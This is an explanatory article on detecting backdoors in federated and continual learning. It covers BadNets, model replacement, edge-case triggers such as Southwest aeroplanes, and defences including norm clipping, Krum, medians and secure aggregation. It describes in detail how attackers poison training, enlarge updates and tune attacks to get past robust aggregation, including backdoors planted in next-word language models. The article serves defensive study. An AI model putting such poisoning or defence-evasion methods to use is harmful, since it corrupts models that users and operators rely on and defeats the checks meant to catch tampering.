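# Detecting backdoors and dormant triggered behaviour in federated and continual learning

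## What a planted trigger is, and what a detector can see

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Planting a backdoor requires some influence over training, which outsiders can easily get in federated and continual learning. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, often with data from a new source each time. Any of these contributors may be dishonest, and whoever runs the training wants to find out before deploying the model.

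### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the basic method, with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages, so there are good reasons not to collect it on a server. In federated learning, the text stays on the phone and the training happens there.

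The work proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Each of them trains the model for a while on its own data and sends the result back. The server then takes an average in which participants with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

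Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that participant $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by all participants in the round. A participant's update is the difference between the model it received and the model it returned.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 2.0, and three participants have 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training they return 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. The server weights each value by the participant's share of the examples, so the new value is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.05. Equivalently, the participants' updates are +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1, and their weighted average is +0.05. A real model has millions of parameters or more, and the server does the same calculation for each.

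This is still the most common way of combining updates, according to a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. It has no step that checks whether an update is honest. Such a check is hard to add because participants' data differ in kind and amount. An honest participant who texts in Welsh will send back a different update from an honest participant who texts in English. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that this heterogeneity undermines the usual defences, including robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule, such as the median, that limits the influence of outliers.

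### Learning in sequence, and forgetting

A neural network that learns task A and then task B tends to forget A, often abruptly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on B changes the parameters that mattered for A, with no constraint to preserve them. Continual learning aims to train a network on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Most methods either replay old data or penalise changes to important parameters.

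Replay means mixing examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. The examples can be stored, or a language model can generate its own. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small model of 2 million parameters four tasks in sequence: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next one. When the model first generated examples of its old tasks and then trained on those as well, the forgetting disappeared. However, a model that has already filled its capacity has to overwrite something to learn anything new, even with replay.

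The penalty approach needs no old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues train on task B with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

The first term is the error on B. The second is a penalty with one entry for each parameter: $w_1$ is the current value of the first parameter, $a_1$ is its value after task A, $F_1$ is an estimate of how much it matters for A, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for the important ones. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and training on B moves two parameters by 0.5. If $F$ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, the first move adds 1.25 to the penalty and the second adds 0.0125, so training on B will mostly change the parameter that matters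 less for A. In a test on ten Atari games, where human-level play on all ten would score 10, an agent with ordinary training never scored above 1, but with the penalty it learned several of the games.

The model learns a backdoor as it learns anything else, so later training may erase it. But a method that protects old learning may protect the backdoor too.

Continuous training is easily confused with continual learning. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two in a footnote to *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, although their title uses "continual" for continuous training. In continuous training, the model trains indefinitely because the data keep changing, and only its performance on current data matters. For example, a keyboard model that follows this year's slang need not remember last year's. Because there is no last round, a defender's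 filter that misses a few malicious updates each time keeps missing them, and the backdoor slowly builds up. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage.

### The stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) and does not involve federated learning. In it, a customer pays someone else to train a model and gets back a backdoored one. Gu and colleagues trained a model to recognise road signs, using 8,612 images of American signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). Some of the training images were extra copies of stop signs with a small picture added, about the size of a Post-it note, and the label "speed limit". The small picture is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

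| Model | Clean signs read correctly | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

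The two columns of percentages are the two measures that nearly all later work reports. Wang and colleagues define them over two separate test sets. Main-task accuracy is the share of a clean set $T_b$ that the model $f$ gets right, and attack success rate is the share of a triggered set $T_m$ to which it gives the target label $\ell$:

$$\text{MTA} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T_b : f(x)=y\}|}{|T_b|} \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T_m : f(x)=\ell\}|}{|T_m|}$$

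A model can have both high accuracy on clean images and a high attack success rate, because the two are measured on different images and training doesn't force a trade-off between them. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that only detects the sticker, with a switch at the end that picks between their outputs. A single network can learn to do all three jobs, and the sticker detection has little effect on clean signs because they have no sticker. In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the backdoor, and at least 99.91% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label.

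Even a test set that contained the occasional trigger would not help much. If one sign in 10,000 carries the sticker and the model misreads all of them, its overall accuracy drops by about 0.01 percentage points. Researchers can measure the attack success rate, but this requires triggered images, and a defender in the field does not know the trigger.

### Three ways of being dormant

The road-sign model passes its tests because the test images lack the trigger. This is what it ordinarily means for a backdoor to be dormant, and it is why Gu and colleagues conclude that validation on clean images cannot be enough, however many are used.

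In federated learning, the attacker can also be absent from most rounds. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a plausible scale for a phone keyboard of perhaps 10,000 users in each round, out of 10 million, so a person who controls one phone would take part in about one round in a thousand. In the other rounds, the server could examine every update and find nothing wrong, while the shared model might still carry a backdoor from an earlier round.

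A backdoor can also be unfinished, so that even the right trigger has no effect until later training makes the backdoor work. This is the hardest case to test for, because a tester who knew the trigger would still pass the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) describes a related attack that targets one task in a sequence and stays dormant until the model performs that task.

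### What the detector has to work with

Detection methods differ mainly in what they need to look at, and federated learning takes some of it away.

| Material | What a detector could look for | Does the server have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | Wrong labels, a patch that keeps turning up | No, the data stay with the participants |
| Single updates | A participant whose update is unlike the others | Yes, unless the system uses secure aggregation |
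| The sum of the updates | A round after which the shared model behaves oddly | Yes |
| The finished weights | Traces of a trigger, found by search or by testing | Yes |
| Outputs in use | Strange answers once the trigger appears | Only if it also runs the model for its users |

Losing access to the raw data probably hurts detection most. Anyone who looked through the road-sign training set would have seen stop signs with stickers on them, labelled as speed limits. Wang and colleagues point out that defences that work out the trigger from the training examples cannot run on a federated server, because the server does not see those examples. A detector there has to rely on indirect evidence.

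The finished weights are indirect evidence of this sort. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign models (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that became active only when the trigger was present. They found these neurons by comparing the network's activity on clean and triggered images, which a defender who does not have the trigger cannot do.

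Individual updates are often the best evidence a federated server has, but privacy engineering may also deny it access to them. An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in a typical keyboard model, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so the changed parameters reveal which of those words the user typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server compute the sum of the updates without learning anything else about any individual update.

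The core of it is simple enough to do by hand. Multiply each update in the earlier example by the participant's number of examples, which gives 50, 60 and −60, with a sum of 50. Each pair of participants now agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Say the first and second agree on 17, the first and third on −40, and the second and third on 8. Then the server receives:

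- from the first participant, 50 + 17 − 40 = 27
- from the second, 60 − 17 + 8 = 51
- from the third, −60 + 40 − 8 = −28

The three numbers add up to 50 because every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. Individually, they are of no use to the server. (The real protocol draws the masks from a fixed range of whole numbers and lets sums wrap around at the end, so that each masked value looks completely random. It also works if up to a third of the participants drop out halfway.) The server divides 50 by 1,000 examples and gets the same +0.05 as before. It would have got the same result if all three participants had moved the parameter by exactly +0.05, so it cannot tell the two rounds apart.

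*DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient version of such a protocol, points out that updates travel in clear text without one. *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that using one makes the server less able to detect malicious participants.

### Few attackers, many suspects

Suppose that the server does see single updates. It has 1,000 participants, of whom 10 are malicious, and a detector that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average this detector flags 9.5 malicious participants and 49.5 honest ones (5% of 990), or 59 altogether. Only 9 or 10 of the 59 are guilty:

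$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

Catching more of the attackers would barely change this. Even if the detector caught all 10, the share of flagged participants who were attackers would rise only to about 17%. The false alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 5% to below 1% before most flagged participants were attackers. A server that excludes everyone it flags also loses about 50 honest participants, who are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector that looks for unusual updates will tend to flag people with unusual data, which the model may not be able to get from anyone else.

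Testing everyone twice would probably repeat some of the same mistakes, because an honest participant who fails the first test for texting in Welsh will still be texting in Welsh at the second. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 9 malicious participants and 2 or 3 honest ones would fail both, so most of the suspects would be guilty.

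## The first federated backdoor: one participant replaces the shared model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that averaging one dishonest participant's update with many honest ones does not protect the shared model if the server accepts updates of any size. In their experiments, one participant could replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round, an attack they called model replacement. It needs an update many times larger than an honest one, so a defender can look for unusually large updates.

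### Striped cars and pasta from Astoria

The triggers were ordinary features of the input, so nobody had to add a marker, such as a sticker, to activate the backdoor. In the image task, the backdoored model labelled certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. In the next-word task, it completed a phrase chosen by the attacker with a word the attacker wanted, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

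| | Images | Next words |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes | Reddit posts from November 2017 |
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Participants per round | 10 | 100 |
| Parameters in the model | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Server's learning rate (explained below) | 1 | 800 |

Each run of the single attack lasted 100 rounds, and the malicious participant took part in only one round, after five ordinary ones. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, while main-task accuracy did not change. When the attacker trained on poisoned data and sent back the result without scaling it up, one round was not enough to introduce the backdoor.

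Model replacement also far outperformed data poisoning when attackers controlled several participants and took part repeatedly. For images, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, model replacement with 0.01% of the participants (about eight people) reached an average success rate of 50%. The number that data poisoning needed to match this is less clear, because the paper gives 2.5% in its results, which would be about 2,000 people, but 400 people in its introduction.

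The image results rest on few pictures, since the data set contains only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures of each kind and rotated and cropped them to make 1,000 test versions. They also divided the data so that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. They say the attack still succeeds when honest participants have similar pictures, but that the model then forgets the backdoor faster.

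Honest training weakened the backdoors at different speeds. One of the weaker ones, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds after the attack. Backdoors inserted very early in training disappeared quickly because honest updates are still large at that stage and overwrite them. Backdoors inserted near the end tended to last much longer. In the image task, the backdoor's success rate fell after the attack and then rose again as honest training continued, so even a defender who knew the trigger could have tested the model during the dip and concluded that the backdoor was nearly gone.

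### Why the update has to be so large

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's step in each round as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model, $u_i$ is the update from participant $i$, $m$ is the number of participants in the round, and $n$ is the number of participants in the whole system, not the number of their examples. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the model moves in each round. If $\eta = n/m$, the model moves by the plain average of the round's updates.

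Every update shrinks by the factor $\eta/n$ on its way into the shared model. In the image task this factor is 1/100, so a poisoned update of ordinary size makes only a hundredth of the change that its sender wanted, and later honest training easily undoes it. Now suppose that the attacker wants the next shared model to be a backdoored model $x$. Setting $w_{t+1} = x$ and solving for the attacker's own update $u_a$ gives

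$$u_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t) - \sum_{\text{others}} u_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t)$$

The approximation leaves out the honest updates, which roughly cancel near the end of training because they point in different directions. This leaves the intended change multiplied by $n/\eta$, which is 100 in the image task and 83,293/800, or about 104, in the word task.

The attacker does not always need the full factor. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that the honest updates did not cancel in their experiments, and they used multipliers between 1 and the number of participants. The multiplier had to be larger when the participants' data were more alike. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also had high success rates with multipliers below 100. A detector should therefore check for unusually large updates rather than updates of exactly the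 predicted size.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, call the attack highly effective but less realistic than slowly repeated poisoning, because replacing a model unnoticed typically takes privileged access. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, assumed an attacker who controls only their own devices. The simple version of the attack does depend on the server accepting oversized updates, which it can easily refuse.

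### Limiting the size of an update

The size, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server can choose a bound $S$ and scale down any update that exceeds it:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right)$$

Norm clipping limits the size of each update before the server averages them. Suppose there are 100 participants, $\eta$ is 1, and honest updates have size 1. An attacker who wants to move the shared model by 1 has to send an update of size 100, because the server multiplies each update by 1/100. If the server first clips the update to size 1, the model moves by only 0.01. The server doesn't have to identify malicious participants, so mistakes do less harm than they do with filtering. An honest participant with an unusually large update loses some influence but stays in the round.

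The server can also add a little random noise to the combined update to drown out what is left of the backdoor. Clipping and noise can also provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one participant, but a meaningful guarantee requires much more noise.

An attacker who knows the bound can keep an update within it, so how well clipping works depends on how much harm such an update can still do. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, measured this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by certain people as 1s. The server took a plain average over the round, so an attacker had to enlarge an update by a factor of about 30 to replace the shared model. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2.

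Sun and colleagues included one attacker, who knew the bound, in every round. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding noise helped. They give the noise level as 0.025, but call it a variance in the text and a standard deviation in the figure. The attack was also less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of all participants.

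Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective on the word task, with 1,000 participants per round. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

The two results can be reconciled. Sun and colleagues assumed that honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the 7s under attack, so honest training kept repairing the damage. Honest training does less to remove a backdoor whose trigger honest participants rarely encounter, and planting such a backdoor can also take a smaller update. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed the last word of the trigger sentence from "is" to the much rarer "tastes", the size of the update needed to plant "delicious" fell from 53.3 to 26.7. A bound between those values would clip the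 first update but not the second, which makes backdoors with rare triggers particularly hard to stop by clipping. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounded attack they tested may not be the strongest possible.

Later tests suggest that the effect of clipping also depends on the type of data. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a clipping bound of 10 reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 26% without hurting main-task accuracy. With the same bound on Reddit text, three backdoors still succeeded 62%, 60% and 70% of the time, and adding a little noise lowered the first two rates to 57% and 55%. Clipping is probably still worth using because it takes little compute.

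### Checking direction and accuracy

Besides its size, an update has a direction. The usual measure for comparing two directions is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Making an update 100 times larger leaves its direction unchanged, so checking cosine similarity cannot replace a size limit. It is also hard to choose a typical update to compare against. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were almost at right angles to one another, so a malicious update at right angles to all of them did not stand out. Comparing each returned model with the current shared model worked better and could expose a plainly enlarged update. But an attacker who trained with this check in mind still planted the backdoor while keeping the similarity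 high.

A server with some data of its own can instead test every returned model before averaging. Enlarging an update may reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an unusually poor score might indicate an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on images, starting from a shared model that was already 91% accurate and training it for another 100 rounds. Even so, 28 of the 100 participants, all honest but with lopsided data, at least once returned a model with only 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Rejecting such models would discard many honest participants' models, which they expected to badly harm the shared model.

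### Krum and the medians

Researchers in distributed computing had already studied Byzantine behaviour, in which machines send arbitrary messages because of a fault or an attack. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of updates can withstand even one such machine. An attacker who controls it and knows the other updates can send an update that makes the sum equal any value they choose.

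They proposed a rule called Krum instead. With $n$ updates in a round, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance from each update to every other.
2. For each update, it adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Leaving out the larger distances matters because, if they counted, several malicious participants could send extreme updates that shift the centre of the whole group, and an accomplice's update near the new centre would be selected.

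Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two simpler rules. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values it has received for each parameter and keeps the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose that a model has one parameter, five honest participants send 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, and two malicious ones send 9 and 10. Krum then adds up the three smallest squared distances for each update:

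| Update | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 104.76 | 135.56 |

Krum selects 1.3, the value with the lowest score. The median is 1.6, and the trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest values, is 1.63. All three are close to 1.4, the average of the honest values, while the plain average of all seven values is 3.71.

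A real update has many parameters, and a median for each of them separately may produce a combination that nobody sent. The geometric median treats each returned model as one point in space. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, define it as the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the returned models $w_k$, where $a_k$ is the participant's usual weight in the average:

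$$\min_z \sum_k a_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

There is no direct formula for $z$, so the computation starts with a guess. Each participant gets a new weight, which is $a_k$ divided by the distance between its model and the guess. The weighted average of the models is the next guess, and the process repeats. For equal $a_k$, a model 100 units away gets a hundredth of the weight of one that is 1 unit away. Three repetitions were enough in practice, and malicious participants cannot move the result arbitrarily far as long as they hold less than half of the total original weight.

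The guarantees for Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need honest updates that resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume that they all come from one distribution, and also that $n$ is greater than $2f + 2$. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its data from the same source. Participants with heterogeneous data violate both assumptions. Yin and colleagues also show that robustness has a limit even when the data are uniform. If each of $m$ machines has $s$ examples and a share $q$ of the machines is malicious, then for a well-behaved class of problems no method can push the error below roughly

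$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(q + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

Recruiting more participants shrinks the second term but does nothing about $q$.

More fundamentally, this work aims to make training converge, and training can converge on a backdoored model that works perfectly well on ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. In a round with 1,000 participants, the honest updates were widely scattered, so Krum had a high chance of selecting a backdoored model close to the current shared one, even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. Because Krum applies the selected update without averaging, the attacker no longer needs to enlarge its update, which removes the most obvious trace of model replacement.

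They expected Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, to be similarly vulnerable. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) have since given the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with bounds never worse than Krum's. They measure robustness by how accurately the rule estimates the average of the honest participants' updates, so the proof does not rule out a backdoor that needs only a small deviation from that average.

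The medians resisted replacement better, but with lower accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that a coordinate-wise median protects against replacement, but with no attack under way, their next-word model reached only 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation, compared with 19.3% with averaging. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which Krum, the median and the trimmed mean failed to detect backdoors because heterogeneous data masked the malicious updates. Pillutla and colleagues tested the geometric median against corrupted images and text, and against participants who sent updates that reversed the average, but not against backdoors. It withstood the reversed updates, where averaging usually failed, but these are much more conspicuous than a backdoor.

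### When the server sees only the sum

To run any of these checks itself, a server needs to see individual updates. Under secure aggregation it receives only masked updates, so it cannot measure their size or direction, or the distance between them. The protocol limits the range of numbers, but that range must be wide enough to hold the sum of everyone's values, so one participant can send a value as large as that sum. Bonawitz and colleagues analysed a version in which all users follow the protocol honestly. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to make backdoors detectable again, points out that masking lets an attacker submit any parameters.

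Pillutla and colleagues designed their geometric median to work with ordinary secure aggregation. Each repetition is a weighted average, so the server can compute it that way, with about three times the communication. But each participant has to compute its own new weight, and an attacker could lie about it. Pillutla and colleagues exclude that case and note that no rule built only from secure averages can be robust to participants who cheat during aggregation as well as training.

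A zero-knowledge proof would let a participant convince the server that its update is no larger than the bound without revealing anything else about the update, so the server would not have to trust the participant. The server refuses any submission without a valid proof. It cannot shrink an oversized update itself, so honest participants have to clip their updates before masking them. Sun and colleagues suggested using these proofs to combine clipping with secure aggregation, but considered an efficient implementation an open problem. *RoFL* (2021) adds private checks of this kind to secure aggregation, and argues that size limits are attractive despite their clear weaknesses if the checks are efficient enough. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), practical systems still tend to use simple statements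 because proofs add to the computation participants must do. Proving an update's size also does not exclude a backdoor that fits within the bound.

Another option is to split the computation between two servers. A participant whose value is 50 might send 83 to one server and −33 to the other, choosing the split at random. Neither number reveals the value on its own, but the servers can each add up the shares they receive and combine their totals to get the sum. With more elaborate protocols, they can also compute the size of an update or the distance between two updates without either server seeing the updates, which would make clipping or Krum possible again. This protects privacy only if the servers do not pool their shares. Computing distances this way is also computationally demanding, because distances are not linear and, as Pillutla and colleagues point out, secure computation between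 several parties is generally most efficient for linear operations such as averages. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) presents a secure aggregation scheme that resists malicious users through a different cryptographic construction, and discusses Krum as a suitable rule.

Participants may also want evidence that the server applied its checks fairly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server excludes updates whose directional similarity falls below a threshold. It then proves to outsiders that it calculated the similarities, applied the threshold and averaged the remaining updates correctly. The proofs do not disclose which participants it rejected or how many.

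## Triggers made of rare inputs: the aeroplane experiment

A limit on the size of updates works poorly against backdoors with rare triggers, and Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built an attack around this weakness. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who described backdoor leakage.) Their triggers are natural inputs that a model would normally get right but that hardly ever occur in its training or test data. In the main example, the model learns to classify aeroplanes in the livery of Southwest Airlines as trucks. They call such backdoors edge-case backdoors, and tried them on five tasks:

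| Task | Participants | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest aeroplanes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
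| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

The aeroplane task used 245 downloaded photographs of Southwest planes, with 49 held back for testing. The 196 test images were made by rotating those 49, so the success rates are based on 49 different photographs.

### How rare is rare?

A set of inputs counts as edge-case if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$, for some small $p$ above zero. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with zero probability because these are easier to detect. To check that the Swedish 7s qualified, they modelled the distribution of a digit classifier's internal activations on ordinary digits, and found that the Swedish 7s were much less probable under this model.

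A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Attack of the Tails* (2020) appeared, found this definition loose because almost any images from outside the original data set would probably also score low. The same referee asked how the attack differed from the earlier one with striped cars. The difference seems to be mostly one of degree, since CIFAR-10 contains a few dozen of those cars but no Southwest planes.

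Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rarity may help an attacker. Suppose that the attacker changes the weights $W$ of one layer by $\Delta$, so that the layer treats ordinary inputs as before but the trigger input leads to the wrong answer. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the activations that enter the layer for the trigger input and for an ordinary one, and let $\varepsilon$ be a disturbance of $x$ that would have fooled the original model. For their construction,

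$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert W\varepsilon \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

If the network represents the trigger input almost identically to an ordinary one, the denominator is small and the attacker needs a large change. A rare input tends to be further away, so a smaller change may be enough. But the formula gives only the minimum change. The proof that a small change is also sufficient assumes that the layer's activations for all the examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. Another referee doubted that this holds in practice.

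### What a clean test can rule out

None of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set shows a Southwest plane, so a model can misclassify every Southwest plane without lowering its test score.

Now suppose that the tester is in a much better position and recognises a triggered failure whenever one occurs. The tester draws $n$ inputs at random from those that the model will meet in use. If a share $p$ of these inputs triggers the backdoor, the probability that all $n$ tests miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest trigger frequency that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean result:

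$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without misbehaviour, the trigger could still occur in as many as 0.03% of inputs. A model that handles 10 million inputs a day could then misbehave up to 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one input in a million would take 3 million clean tests, and somebody would have to check the answer to each one.

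Even this bound applies only to the distribution the tester samples from. Southwest planes have a frequency of zero in CIFAR-10, so testing on a million more images from the same source would not reveal the backdoor, but a camera at an airport that Southwest serves would record the trigger all day. An attacker can also present the trigger deliberately, so its natural frequency doesn't matter in that case. Wang and colleagues expect such failures to be infrequent overall but to fall mostly on small groups, such as people in a particular ethnic dress or with handwriting uncommon in the United States. They also prove that detecting a backdoor is computationally intractable in the worst case, so inspecting the model directly won't always work.

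### Testing the defences

The attack worked when 0.5–1% of participants were malicious. In the main tests of defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round. The photograph and tweet tasks had ten participants per round, so one update in a hundred was malicious. Less frequent attacks also introduced the backdoor, but took longer.

Wang and colleagues tested norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a little random noise added to the shared model. They plotted the success rates as curves, and their conclusions depend on what the attacker could do:

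- An attacker who could only change their own training data failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on photographs. Clipping and the geometric median slowed this attacker down but did not stop the backdoor. On tweets, Krum still blocked it but Multi-Krum did not.
- An attacker who also controlled the training, and kept the returned model close to the shared one, got past all five defences after tuning. Krum even helped this attacker, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found with model replacement.

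More noise could stop the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on Southwest planes, measured against their correct label, fell even more. One referee wondered whether the noise was correctly calibrated, and another asked why the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean were missing.

In all of these tests, only the attacker had pictures of the rare planes. Wang and colleagues then divided the rare examples so that attackers held all, half or 10% of them, and honest participants held the rest with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest participants held more of the examples. It was still relatively strong with an even split, which surprised a referee who had expected equal numbers of right and wrong labels to weaken the backdoor more.

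The referee suspected that the two kinds of example were distributed differently among participants, and the Reddit task supports this. In that task, the even split scattered 40,000 copies of a positive sentence about Athens at random among 80,000 participants, so few had more than one or two. The attacker's data contained the negative sentence 100 times. An honest participant with one copy of the positive sentence among many other sentences probably trains the model on it only weakly.

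### The same attack in a common benchmark

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many attacks and defences under the same conditions, including the two defences that the referee had missed. The attacker controlled 10% of participants, far more than in the original experiment, and the participants' data were heterogeneous. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and the table gives the average success rate over the last 30 for two kinds of trigger, a fixed pattern of pixels and rare inputs.

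| Defence | Photographs, pixel pattern | Photographs, rare inputs | Handwriting, pixel pattern | Handwriting, rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
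| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Krum almost eliminated the pixel-pattern backdoor on handwriting but did nothing against the one triggered by rare inputs, so a defence that has passed tests with artificial patterns may still fail against rare inputs. The robust learning rate did best. With this defence, if too few participants' updates agree on which direction to change a parameter, the server moves it the opposite way.

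The average makes its result on photographs look more reassuring than it is. The backdoor's success rate reached 100% at some point in the run and stayed above 50% for 133 rounds after the attackers had left.

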